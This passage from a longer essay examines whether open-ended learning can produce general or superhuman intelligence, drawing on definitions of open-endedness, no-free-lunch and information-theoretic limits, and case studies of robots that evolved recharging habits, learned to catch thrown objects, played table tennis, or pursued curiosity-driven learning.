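Hughes and colleagues argue that artificial superhuman intelligence requires open-ended invention. They define such intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies accumulate knowledge by open-ended invention, so a machine that surpasses them must be capable of it too. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that training on a fixed collection of human text will produce this ability, because discovery requires continually adjusting to what one has just found, and people rarely write down how their ideas developed.

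The conclusion depends largely on what counts as a task. If the tasks include making new discoveries without end, it follows almost directly from the definition of superhuman intelligence. If they don't, a machine could outperform everyone at every existing task, stop learning, and still be superhuman.

The role of the observer is a more serious difficulty. A student of engineering might learn from a series of new aircraft designs that would baffle a mouse and bore a sufficiently advanced alien, so the designs are open-ended only for the student. A superhuman machine whose work no person could follow would fail the learnability condition for human observers, however capable it was. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. Superhuman ability therefore can't require open-endedness for humans, though a machine that people can understand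 and use may require it.

Meeting the definition doesn't imply rising intelligence either. A program a few lines long could use random strings of letters in place of the lab's ideas, adding one to a list each day and printing the whole list. If the observer's error is the number of strings it fails to predict, ℓ(t, T) is again T − t. The program meets both conditions for as long as it has memory to store the list, without becoming more intelligent.

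Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features of an artifact matter, which allows for the objection that nobody cares about random strings. Someone must then supply a good sense of what matters. Clune left a similar problem unsolved when he asked how to reward an environment for producing intelligence. Even with a sensible observer, an open-ended system's skill may be narrow. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended for human observers, although it could only play Go.

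Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, also object that novelty and learnability don't show whether a learner's capabilities improve. They ask how much information about its surroundings a learner needs to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some learner can keep raising its reward so that the information required grows in proportion to time. A choice among eight levers fails this test, because three bits can specify the best lever.

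Zhu and Van Roy also constructed an environment that meets the new definition. In effect, it has an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount. Most switches lower the reward, but about 16% raise it, so a learner can always do better by finding more good ones. The new definition ties learning to reward, which the random strings lack. But a learner finds its thousandth good switch the same way it found its first, so even this kind of endless improvement needn't lead to general intelligence.

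### Why "no free lunch" doesn't rule out a general learner

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under certain conditions, all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. People sometimes cite these theorems to argue that a general-purpose learner is mathematically impossible.

If each of four days is either sunny or rainy, there are 16 possible sequences. One forecaster always predicts that day four will be like day three, and another always predicts the opposite. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, each forecaster is right in eight of them, and even three sunny days in a row don't help predict the fourth. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of this result and notes that people often use it to argue for specialised learning methods.

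Real weather doesn't behave like this, because tomorrow's weather depends on today's. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand long sequences of zeros and ones have a description even ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

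The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption about which worlds are likely. A general preference for simple explanations is enough, in principle, for learning in a world that has a simple description. This helps the case for undesigned intelligence, because such a preference contains hardly any knowledge of particular tasks. However, no program can find the simplest explanation in every case, so a practical learner has to use an approximation, which people currently usually design.

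### What a machine can learn from its own output

Suppose a machine can no longer observe the world and has to learn from text that it writes itself. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out what it can't do. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D everything the machine has to go on, and Y anything it computes from D. Write I(M; Y) for the amount of information that Y contains about M. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives:

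I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

If a machine has no evidence of how a tossed coin landed, the odds remain even no matter how much it writes about the coin.

A language model also doesn't improve just by imitating itself. If the only goal is to match the old model's output, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Copying from a limited sample tends to lose rare items. In a simple model used by Zenil and colleagues, each generation consists of 100 random samples from the one before, and diversity falls by 1% per generation on average, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. Real language models are more complicated, and filtering the data or keeping the original data can change the outcome.

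A small amount of outside information can be enough to remove errors. In another simple model, each new generation mixes the old one with correct outside data. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps shrinking toward zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

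The main reply to the information argument is that having information isn't the same as being able to use it. The rules of Go are short, and they determine what perfect play is. So by the usual measures of information, a program that starts with the rules and becomes the world's best player has learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these measures don't capture what the program learned because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules and a champion's knowledge would be equivalent.

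Epiplexity is a proposed measure of the patterns in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn, leaving out the randomness. It is defined as the length of one program, chosen from all those that can model the data within a time limit. The chosen program is the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its help. Computation can increase epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching cells on and off in a grid produce shapes that travel and collide. An observer without enough computing power to calculate every cell can still learn how the shapes behave.

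Zenil and colleagues largely accept this point. They agree that more computation can uncover what the data already imply, and they don't count self-play as a closed loop, because the rules of the game determine who won. Computation alone can answer a question only if the information a machine already has determines the answer. The rules of chess are enough to work out whether a position is won, but a medical textbook may not contain enough information to show whether a new drug works.

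Mathematics is the most favourable case for self-improvement, because a proof checker can determine whether a proof follows from the axioms. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) imagined a closed system that invents intermediate results, checks its proofs and builds on them until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that a closed system can master any skill if it has enough resources, sufficiently varied experience, and feedback that stays in line with what an outside observer wants. He acknowledged that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting such feedback.

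Two years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Their proof shows how far a machine can go beyond the results people have already written down. But Claude had learned from human text and worked with a mathematician, so the proof doesn't show that a closed system could have started from nothing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

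Outside those fields, a machine usually has to observe the world to learn about it. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent a robot from doing this, because each new observation, such as bumping into a chair leg, adds data to D.

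## A robot that evolved the habit of recharging

A robot that collects its own data from the world has to keep its battery charged. In 1949 the brain researcher William Grey Walter built two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, each with a light sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* how Walter meant them to recharge. With a fresh battery, a tortoise approached moderate light but veered away from bright light, so it stayed out of its hutch, which had a bright lamp inside. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifiers would weaken until the lamp no longer repelled it, and it would drive in and reach the charger.

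In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) describes the tortoises as if they routinely recharged themselves. But Holland found no record of the whole cycle ever working, and Walter himself expected most tortoises to run out of power if he left them alone. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never got a charger. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a restored tortoise and modern replicas haven't completed the cycle either.

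In the early 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built machines that recharged themselves. The lab's *The Mobile Automaton* (1962) describes the first, which slid an arm along the corridor wall until switches on its end detected the outline of a socket's cover plate, then pushed two prongs into the socket. It once ran for 21 hours, recharging about 25 times.

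Its successor, known as the Beast, once ran for 40.6 hours, according to *1962-5*, a web page that includes letters from Ron McConnell, who worked on the robot as a student engineer. McConnell recalled that the team built its logic circuits by hand. If the Beast plugged itself in and found no power, a function called THWIT, for "The Hell With It", made it unplug and move on. A magazine reporter who visited in 1964 judged its ability to learn "more apparent than real" in an article reprinted in *1962-3*. All these machines sought power because their builders designed them to.

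### An arena with a lamp in the corner

Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to know whether a robot could start recharging itself without being told to. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) describes two experiments they ran with a Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 mm across. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the neural network that controlled the robot.

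They began with a corridor and a detailed fitness function, which rewarded speed, straight driving and distance from the walls. Within 100 generations the robot was driving smooth laps. The fitness function did not specify which end should face forward, and the robot could drive equally well in either direction, but it had six distance sensors on one side and only two on the other. Networks that drove with the two-sensor side in front got stuck in corners and soon died out.

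For the recharging experiment, they put the robot in a 40 by 45 cm arena in a dark room. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and under it they painted a patch of floor black to represent a charger. The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled at once if the robot drove onto the patch. Each network's turn ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first.

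The network had 12 inputs: eight distance sensors, two light sensors, a sensor under the robot that detected the black patch, and a battery gauge. These fed five hidden units, which fed two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The hidden units were recurrent, meaning each also received the hidden units' activity from the previous step. This gave the network a short memory, so it could respond differently to the same sensor readings depending on what had just happened.

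Each network's behaviour depended on 102 numbers: 95 connection strengths and seven thresholds. The algorithm started with 100 networks whose numbers were random, and each took a turn controlling the same robot. Between turns, the robot moved at random for five seconds so that the next network wouldn't start where the last had stopped. Higher-scoring networks were likely to have more copies in the next generation. The algorithm swapped sections of numbers between some pairs of copies and made small random changes to some of the numbers. A network's numbers never changed during its turn, so no single network learned anything.

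At each step off the patch, a network earned

V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active distance sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot earns most by driving fast and staying away from walls. The formula contains no term for the charger, the lamp or the battery, and it no longer rewards driving straight. A robot could do reasonably well by spinning on the spot in the middle of the arena.

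### Why recharging pays

The score is the sum of these points over the whole turn, divided by 150, the number of steps in the longest possible turn. A robot that never recharges runs for only 50 steps, so even with a perfect 1 at every step it scores 50/150, a third of the maximum.

Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest score a robot could reach in practice was about 0.7. Suppose a robot earns 0.7 at every step off the patch:

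- If it never recharges, it scores 50 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.23.
- If it recharges once, after 45 steps, and spends three steps on the patch, it lives for 98 steps and earns points on 95 of them. It scores 95 × 0.7 / 150 = 0.44.
- If it parks on the patch, it lives for all 150 steps and scores nothing.

One visit nearly doubles the score, but time on the patch earns nothing, so the best plan is to visit seldom and leave quickly.

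The search also needed early behavior to reward, and almost any movement scored something. The patch covered about 3% of the floor, so some random networks in the early generations probably drove over it by luck. Those networks would have lived longer, scored higher, and left more copies, and any change that made crossing the patch more likely would then have spread.

### What evolved

The run took ten days and 240 generations, or 24,000 turns. Floreano and Mondada went into the room only to replace blown bulbs. Scores rose steadily and were still rising when the run ended. When they repeated the experiment starting from different random numbers, scores reached a similar level in 150 generations.

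They then studied the best network of the last generation. The robot it controlled drove quickly across the arena in long, slightly curved paths, turned at the walls, and returned to the patch when about a tenth of its charge remained, enough for five more steps. Then it turned round and left. From a few starting positions, it missed the patch on its first attempt, by 3 cm at most.

To check that the battery level changed the robot's behaviour, the researchers started it from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the charger, and with six steps of charge left it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamp, it drove in circles for its last 18 steps, probably searching for the light. They concluded that it normally began heading for the charger with about a third of its charge left.

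One hidden unit seemed especially important. Its activity stayed low until the battery was running out, then climbed until the robot reached the charger. Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at regularly spaced points in the arena and recorded the unit's activity at each one. The activity was similar at nearby points, so the readings formed a kind of map, which changed with the direction the robot faced. The researchers compared the unit to cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place, but stressed that the resemblance was only in function.

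The map is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unit received signals from the light and distance sensors, whose readings already change gradually across the arena. Even a random network might have shown a similar pattern. The tests with full and empty batteries are better evidence, because they show the robot behaving differently from the same place depending on its charge.

### Whose goal was it?

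Floreano and Mondada wrote that driving straight, finding the charger and returning in time were "sub-goals created by the agent itself". To judge this, it helps to set out what they had supplied:

- **Body and sensors:** the Khepera, with a battery gauge and a floor sensor that served only to detect the patch
- **Learning rule:** copy the 102 numbers, swap sections and make small random changes
- **Starting knowledge:** none in the numbers, but a fixed layout of inputs, hidden units and outputs
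- **Surroundings:** an empty arena with one lamp, directly over the charger
- **Scoring rule:** V(1 − i), added up over a turn that ended when the battery did
- **Rule for keeping changes:** more copies for networks with higher scores

They were right that nobody had told the robot to recharge. They also hadn't told it where the charger was, when to go there, or that the lamp marked the place. The search found all of this. It is a real example of learning replacing knowledge that people would otherwise write in by hand.

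But the score rewarded recharging indirectly. Godzik (2005), in *Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire*, uses this experiment to illustrate an "implicit" score. The formula doesn't include the battery, but a robot that recharges runs longer and has more time to earn points.

Floreano and Mondada made recharging worthwhile by choosing to divide each total by 150. If they had divided by the number of steps the robot lived instead, a robot that never recharged would have scored 0.7, and one that recharged once would have scored 95 × 0.7 / 98 = 0.68. Recharging would have slightly lowered the score, so the habit would probably not have evolved.

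The phrase "created by the agent itself" also overstates the robot's role. Each network's numbers stayed fixed while it drove the robot. The evolutionary algorithm compared thousands of networks and found the habit as a way to meet a goal that people had set. The robot that finally recharged well had inherited the habit.

Floreano and Mondada suggested going further by dropping the score and copying the robots that lived longest, which would be closer to natural evolution. In this arena, though, a robot could live as long as the rules allowed by parking on the charger, so somebody would have to redesign the surroundings to make parking dangerous. In a later review, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, they recommended roughly this, arguing that researchers who want to study how abilities arise should put their effort into harder surroundings instead of more elaborate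 scores. Their proposal would shift some of the design from the scoring rule to the surroundings.

### Ten days, six years and a thousand hours

Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery because a real one would have taken too long. The Khepera's own battery ran for about 40 minutes and needed another 30 to recharge. That 70-minute cycle is 210 times as long as the simulated battery's 20 seconds. At that rate, ten days would have become nearly six years, the figure they gave.

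A faster computer would hardly have shortened this experiment. Over the whole run, the networks needed fewer than a billion additions and multiplications, which a research computer of the late 1990s could have done in a few seconds. The run took ten days because a small robot had to physically drive around.

The habit also depended on an empty floor. When Floreano and Mondada put small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot never learned to reach the charger regularly. One plausible reason is that obstacles made lucky crossings rarer, so the early generations had fewer successes to build on. They also tried adding the obstacles only after the robot had learned to find the charger. That run lasted almost 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and even the best networks could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that this raised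 a serious question about how well the method would work in harsher surroundings.

In a further study, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano first moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger where it was. The robot with the best network drove to the lamp and searched around it until the battery ran out. The network had inherited a rule that worked as long as the lamp and the charger stayed together, and it had no way to change that rule.

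The population as a whole could adapt when the lamp moved. Floreano restarted evolution from generation 240 with the lamp in each of the three other corners. Even the slowest cases took only about 20 generations to produce a network as good as the original best. That was less than a tenth of the time the first run had needed. Some networks that had done badly in the old arena did better in the new one, which gave the search a head start. But each generation took about an hour, so adapting to a lamp moved less than half a metre took most of a day.

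Floreano then took one of the re-adapted populations and moved the lamp back. The best networks still did well, but the average score didn't rise over 30 further generations. He thought the population was running out of variety, because each round of selection had made the networks more alike. He didn't report measuring the variety directly, and he tested only one population, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. He concluded that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm working on a single task can't keep re-adapting indefinitely, which would mean it isn't open-ended.

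### What became of the scaling problem

The failure with obstacles is an example of what Floreano and Mondada call the bootstrapping problem in their review. On a hard enough task, the first networks all score zero, like the bacteria in Clune's example. The usual remedy is to start with an easy version of the task and gradually make it harder.

This can work well when the stages are close together. In the review, networks that evolved in the Khepera's corridor were moved to the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and differently arranged sensors, in a scaled-up corridor. They recovered their earlier scores in about 30 generations. But somebody has to choose the stages, and Floreano and Mondada doubted that this approach would lead to open-ended evolution in the long run.

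Another remedy was to let the robot learn during its lifetime. In an experiment in the same review, the algorithm evolved three properties of each connection instead of its strength: whether the signal excited or inhibited, how fast the strength changed, and which of four learning rules it followed. The simplest rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Every robot started with weak, random connections and adjusted them about three times a second.

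The best robots learned to drive round the corridor within their first few steps, and evolution reached its best scores in about half as many generations as before. This is a modest step towards replacing the hand-made learning rule, since the algorithm picked a rule for each connection. But it picked from four rules that people had taken from neuroscience, and the task was still only to drive round a corridor.

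In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano extended the idea by testing robots with evolved learning rules in new environments. In related experiments, they found that such robots could solve a task requiring several behaviours in sequence, which robots with inherited connection strengths could not solve satisfactorily. This is better evidence that lifetime learning helps with harder tasks, though people still designed the tasks and the possible rules.

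In 2005 Godzik still saw scaling as the central problem. He argued that hand-designed robots become harder to build as their tasks get harder, because people have to design every module. Evolving the controller doesn't remove the difficulty, because the fitness function has to become more complicated too.

He compromised by giving the evolving network a library of ready-made behaviours, such as "turn left" or "go to the light", and letting it choose among them. Some came from earlier evolutionary runs and people wrote others. He tested this on a version of the recharging task. The library makes the search easier because the network doesn't have to learn how to turn before it can learn when to, but it also means that people design more of the system.

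Godzik also gives an example of why a high score can mislead. In one task, a light appeared on the left or right of a corridor, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the far end. Some evolved robots did this without using memory, although the task seemed to require it. They changed direction slightly as they passed the light, then zigzagged between the walls the right number of times to arrive on the correct side. This worked only because the corridor was always the same length.

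Researchers in evolutionary robotics now usually test their designs in simulation, because building and testing thousands or millions of them would cost too much. A simulated robot doesn't have to wait 20 seconds for a battery to run down, so computing power limits the work more than it did in Lausanne. Floreano and Mondada had used a real robot because they doubted that a simulation could capture friction, worn parts and changing light well enough for complex tasks. Researchers therefore still need to check simulation results on a physical machine.

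Engineers programmed the habit of recharging directly into commercial robots. In 2000 Moravec imagined a small vacuum cleaner that would return to a docking station to recharge, and robot vacuum cleaners in millions of homes now do this.

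## Robots that learn to catch a ball

A robot catching a thrown ball has about one second to see the ball, predict its path and move, compared with the about 20 seconds the recharging robot had to find its charger.

In *Catch the Ball* (2020), Dong, Pereida and colleagues calculated how accurate such a robot has to be. A person threw tennis balls from about four metres away, and the robot tried to catch them in a metal cup. The cup was 95 mm wide and the ball 62 mm, so the cup could be at most about 16 mm off-centre. The ball arrived at about 5 metres a second and covered 16 mm in roughly 3 milliseconds, so the robot's timing could be off by no more than that. The robot also stood on a wheeled base of a type that is typically accurate only to about 5 mm, a hundred times worse than the arm.

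A robot with fingers also has to close them before the ball bounces out. According to *Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching* (2026), this is hard for reinforcement learning because the approach, the impact and the grip are closely linked. A slightly different approach changes the impact, which changes whether the grip holds.

### Starting from a human movement

Early researchers chose easier versions of the problem. In the late 1980s Christopher Atkeson and his colleagues had a robot throw a ball at a target, measured the miss, and let the robot correct its aim on the next throw. They then used a similar method to help a robot keep a tennis ball in the air with a paddle. In both cases the robot learned corrections to a movement that people had already programmed.

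About twenty years later, Jens Kober and Jan Peters taught a robot arm to play ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. A person first guided the arm through the swing by hand. When the arm just copied that movement, the ball missed. The arm then refined the movement by trial and error, receiving more reward the closer the ball came to the cup, and within about a hundred tries it was regularly getting the ball in. Random swings would rarely have got the ball above the rim, so the demonstration solved the bootstrapping problem that Floreano and Mondada's robot had faced among obstacles.

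Robots still learn this way. In *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026), a two-handed robot learned to juggle three balls for five cycles after a person put the balls back in its hands only seven times. The robot started with a prior model, which guided its behaviour until it had enough experience of its own.

### One catcher, step by step

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Catch It! Learning to Catch in Flight with Mobile Dexterous Hands*, describe a robot that learned to catch without a demonstration, through reinforcement learning in a simulator. It has a wheeled base, an arm with six joints and a hand with 16. The researchers locked four of the hand's joints to make learning easier.

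A neural network controls the whole robot. It receives the positions of the object and the hand at two successive moments, along with the speed of the base and the positions of the finger joints. Twenty-five times a second, it outputs 18 numbers: two for the speed of the base, three for moving the hand, one for rolling the wrist and twelve for the fingers. An object is in the air for about two seconds, so the network outputs about fifty sets of these numbers per throw. The researchers didn't let the network turn the wrist in the other two directions because doing so made training unstable.

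Training had two stages. In the tracking stage, the fingers stayed still while the network learned to move the base and arm so that the palm reached the object. In the catching stage, the network started with what it had learned about tracking and learned to use the fingers while adjusting how it moved the base and arm.

The reward was a weighted sum of several terms:

- **Approach:** the hand earns points for getting closer to the object than before.
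- **Precision:** the hand earns exp(−50d²), where d is its distance from the object. If d is in metres, that is 0.01 at 30 cm and 0.61 at 10 cm, so the last few centimetres matter most.
- **Orientation:** the palm earns points for lining up with the object's direction of flight.
- **Touch:** the palm earns a point for touching the object, in the tracking stage only.
- **Holding:** the hand earns more the longer it holds the object, in the catching stage only.
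- **Penalties:** the robot loses points for large commands and for pushing a joint past its limit.

This formula rewards almost every part of a catch separately, whereas Floreano and Mondada's had no term for the charger. The robot still had to learn on its own how to coordinate its wheels, arm and fingers to earn those rewards.

Rewarding only completed catches would have been almost useless at the start, when the robot never completed one. *Reflex* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot that learned to catch boxes, gives an idea of how much the extra reward terms matter. With the full reward, the robot caught 76.1% of throws aimed 0.6 m to one side. When the researchers retrained it without all three groups of task rewards, it caught 2.7%.

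Zhang and colleagues ran 64 simulated robots at once. Each throw used a box, ball, ellipsoid, cylinder or capsule of random size and weight, with a random starting point and speed. Some objects landed 1.5 m away, beyond the arm's reach of about 0.8 m, so the robot had to drive to reach them.

In simulation, the robot then caught between 65% and 84% of bowls, bottles, cups and other objects that were new to it, depending on the type. The paper's summary gives a figure of about 80%. A robot that skipped the tracking stage caught only 6% to 22%. Most of the success therefore depended on people's decision to teach tracking before catching.

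### What changed on the real robot

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so a network can learn behaviour that works only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the simulated motors to behave like the real ones. They also randomly varied gravity, the motor settings, the sensor noise and the moment of the throw during training, a method called domain randomisation. A network that works in many slightly inaccurate simulations is more likely to work in the real world.

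One difference needed a separate fix. The simulated base could change direction instantly, but the real one braked whenever it was told to change direction sharply. Adding a filter to smooth the commands raised the share of objects that the real robot's palm touched from 5–15% to about 70%.

But the robot caught no more than 25%. In simulation it had held on to about 84% of the objects its palm touched, but the real one held on to fewer than 40%, mainly because objects bounced off the palm in a way the simulator hadn't reproduced. Zhang and colleagues report the 80% in their abstract but the 25% only in the body of the paper.

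They had also thrown sandbags, which bounce less than most objects. *Catch It All!* (2026), by a different group, points out that a robot can catch sandbags even with bad timing and a weak grip. Its own robot can catch real objects that it never encountered in simulation, thrown underhand or overhand. The paper attributes this to careful design of the rewards and the order of training.

In *Pixel2Catch*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did better with a single ordinary camera fixed behind and above the robot. A ready-made image model outlines the object in each picture. The robot uses the object's position in the picture and how its position, width and height are changing. Width and height are useful because an object looks bigger as it approaches. One network controls the arm and another the hand, each with its own reward. The robot caught about 84% of objects in simulation and about 50%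 in reality, where it caught 63% of cubes, 43% of L-shaped blocks and 43% of triangles.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the position of the object's centre in the picture. In simulation it did nearly as well, at 81%, but the real robot caught just 13%. The simulation results alone would have suggested that the object's apparent size hardly mattered.

### Catchers with more engineering

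The robot that Dong and colleagues built caught about 85% of 75 real throws, but it learned very little of the task. A filter estimates the ball's speed, and an equation that includes gravity and air resistance predicts its path. A planner then chooses where and when to catch the ball and works out a smooth movement, all in about 5 milliseconds.

Learning only helps the joints follow the plan. Each of the arm's six joints and the base's two directions of movement has a small neural network that corrects its commands. The networks reduced the arm's tracking errors by 37% to 57% and the base's by more than 70%. In a difficult setup, the robot caught 30 of 40 balls with the networks and 26 of 40 without them. The four extra catches could easily be luck, but the improvement in tracking is much clearer.

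In *CushionCatch*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) also left the interception to a planner. Their robot learned only how to give way after the ball arrives, using 302 recordings of people catching. This cushioning cut the peak strain on the joints by 28.7%. The robot caught 75 of 81 throws, or 92.59%. The researchers excluded another 19 throws as badly thrown, and if those count as misses, the rate is 75%.

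| | How it tracks the object | What it catches with | What it learned | Caught in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Motion-capture cameras | Metal cup | Corrections to joint commands | 85% |
| Chen and colleagues | Motion-capture cameras | Mesh bag | Cushioning after the catch | 93% of valid throws |
| Zhang and colleagues | Depth camera on the robot | Hand with 12 moving joints | The whole movement | 25% at most |
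| Kim and colleagues | One ordinary camera | Hand with 13 moving joints | The whole movement | 50% |

Comparing these rates doesn't show which method is better. A robot that catches with a cup or a bag doesn't have to grip anything, and motion-capture cameras locate a ball covered in reflective tape far more precisely than one ordinary camera can. The throws and the objects differed too. To find out whether planning beats learning, someone would have to test both on the same robot with the same throws.

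*Reflex* offers a better comparison because people also had to catch the boxes. The real robot caught 65% of throws from 2.5 m, 40% from 5 m and 15% from 7 m, while three people caught 85%, 68% and 28%. The robot was tested on only 20 throws at each distance, so its figures could be off by as much as 20 percentage points.

### Juggling and table tennis in 2026

Lippert, Ploeger and colleagues (2026), in *Catch, Throw, Repeat*, built a robot that juggles with people without learning. It has a funnel for a hand, an equation for the ball's flight and a planner that revises the movement up to 20 times a second. In tests with eight jugglers, the ball reached the robot and returned 87.2% of the time with one ball, 84.3% with two and 75.1% with three, counting the people's mistakes as failures. The robot made 20 catches in the longest run with three balls, against a previous record of four.

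Sutton's examples suggest that learning will eventually outperform such hand-built systems, but it may have little to improve on in juggling, because people already know the short law that governs a ball in flight. Nobody has an equally short formula for how a sandbag settles into a hand, so learning has more to offer there. Simulators are also least reliable at modeling this.

Table tennis is a harder test because spin bends the ball's path and the opponent is trying to win. The Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) quotes Peter Dürr, who leads the work on Sony's robot Ace: "There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis." In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026).

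A year later, Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight of them between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven, including Miyuu Kihara, who ranks 26th among women. Outside umpires attended matches against four of those seven. All eight players were new to the robot, which may have helped it, although the one player who returned for a second session did worse than in her first. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, thought it could reach the top ten among women and about 50th place among men.

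Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes how Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, then used them on the real robot without further training. It has nine ordinary cameras, three more vision systems that measure spin, and a custom arm with eight joints. It reacts in about 20 milliseconds, while elite players need about 230. Ace also learned in training to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, a habit its makers dislike.

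Sony AI attributes the progress since 2025 mostly to retraining rather than redesign. But its engineers also fitted stronger motors to the robot, Ace, removed more than 4 kg from it, enlarged the network, and improved the simulated physics of the ball. When faster shots left Ace less time to react, they added a reward for moving early to where it would hit the ball. They also chose the nine kinds of shot it can play, three directions with three kinds of spin, and used a separate search to find its serves.

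Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said that the robot, Ace, improves by playing against itself. But the company later said that Ace's training shots included some from its matches with people, and that it had to play stronger opponents, including professionals, to collect experience of how they play. Ace therefore depended on human players in a way that AlphaZero, which needed only the rules of Go, did not.

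Humanoid robots have started to play table tennis too. In *PACE*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one that returned at least 92% of serves in simulation, and the real robot could also return balls without retraining. The table tennis robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no cameras of their own, so they relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

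### What carries over to other skills

A learned catch often works on new objects that resemble the old ones. In simulation, the robot that Kim and colleagues trained did as well on unfamiliar shapes as on familiar ones. Size can be a bigger problem, and the humanoid in *Reflex* caught only 25.5% of smaller boxes and 39.7% of larger ones. It reached 86.1% of the larger boxes, so most of its failures with them came from not holding on.

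Practising one skill can help a robot learn a closely related one. The juggling robot in *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* learned the three-ball cascade quickly after it had practised two other patterns. All three patterns use the same arms and the same kind of throw, so the cascade differed little from what the robot had already practised.

Researchers' methods transfer to new tasks much more widely than the robots' skills do. While Ace was training, a second network, called a critic, rated how well it was doing. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the network that moved the arm received only realistic sensor readings. Sony had used the same method in a program that plays a racing game, and Kim and colleagues used it for catching. In each case, though, it was people who applied the method to a new problem.

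### Why one skill says little about general development

For the robot in *Catch It!*, people supplied all six parts:

- its body and sensors: the base, the arm, the hand and a depth camera
- its learning rule: a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO
- its starting knowledge: none about catching at first, then the tracking skill when the catching stage began
- its tasks and surroundings: a physics simulator, five shapes and a range of throws
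- its scoring rule: the weighted reward
- its rule for keeping changes: PPO's updates to the network, in two stages that the researchers had laid out

The reward and the simulator shaped the result most. The reward specified what a good catch looks like at every moment of the flight, and the simulator contained what people know about gravity, motors and collisions. When the simulator modeled bounces incorrectly, the robot handled them incorrectly too.

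These robots are good evidence that learning can replace hand-written instructions for movement. Similar learning methods also work for boxes, sandbags and table tennis balls, which arguably shows something more general, but people had to create a new reward and a new set of simulated situations for each skill. Teaching a robot a hundred skills this way would take a hundred rounds of that work, unless the robot could do some of it itself. Robots that pick their own practice tasks are an attempt at this.

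The reward also doesn't encourage a robot to learn anything else. Once the robot catches every throw, its score has almost no room to rise, and a network that could also open doors would score no higher. A robot that needed less practice and less human preparation for each new skill would be better evidence of general development. Researchers could test for this by giving an experienced robot and an inexperienced one the same unfamiliar task, reward and amount of practice. Ace can beat professionals at hitting a ball, but to catch one it would need a hand, a new reward and a simulator that models grasping.

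## Robots that choose their own practice or rewrite their own skills

Researchers in developmental robotics, which takes its ideas from child development, give a robot curiosity instead of a task. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, argued that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually manage thousands of tasks, and that designing a reward for each one by hand is impractical. People are also poor at ordering the lessons, because a task that looks easy to them may be hard for the robot.

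### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

In the simplest kind of artificial curiosity, a robot predicts what its sensors will read after each action and gets a larger reward the further off its prediction is. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that such a robot might keep running into a wall at full speed, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce.

They rewarded learning progress instead, meaning the fall in prediction error over time. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, measured it roughly like this:

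learning progress = average error 15 predictions ago − average error now
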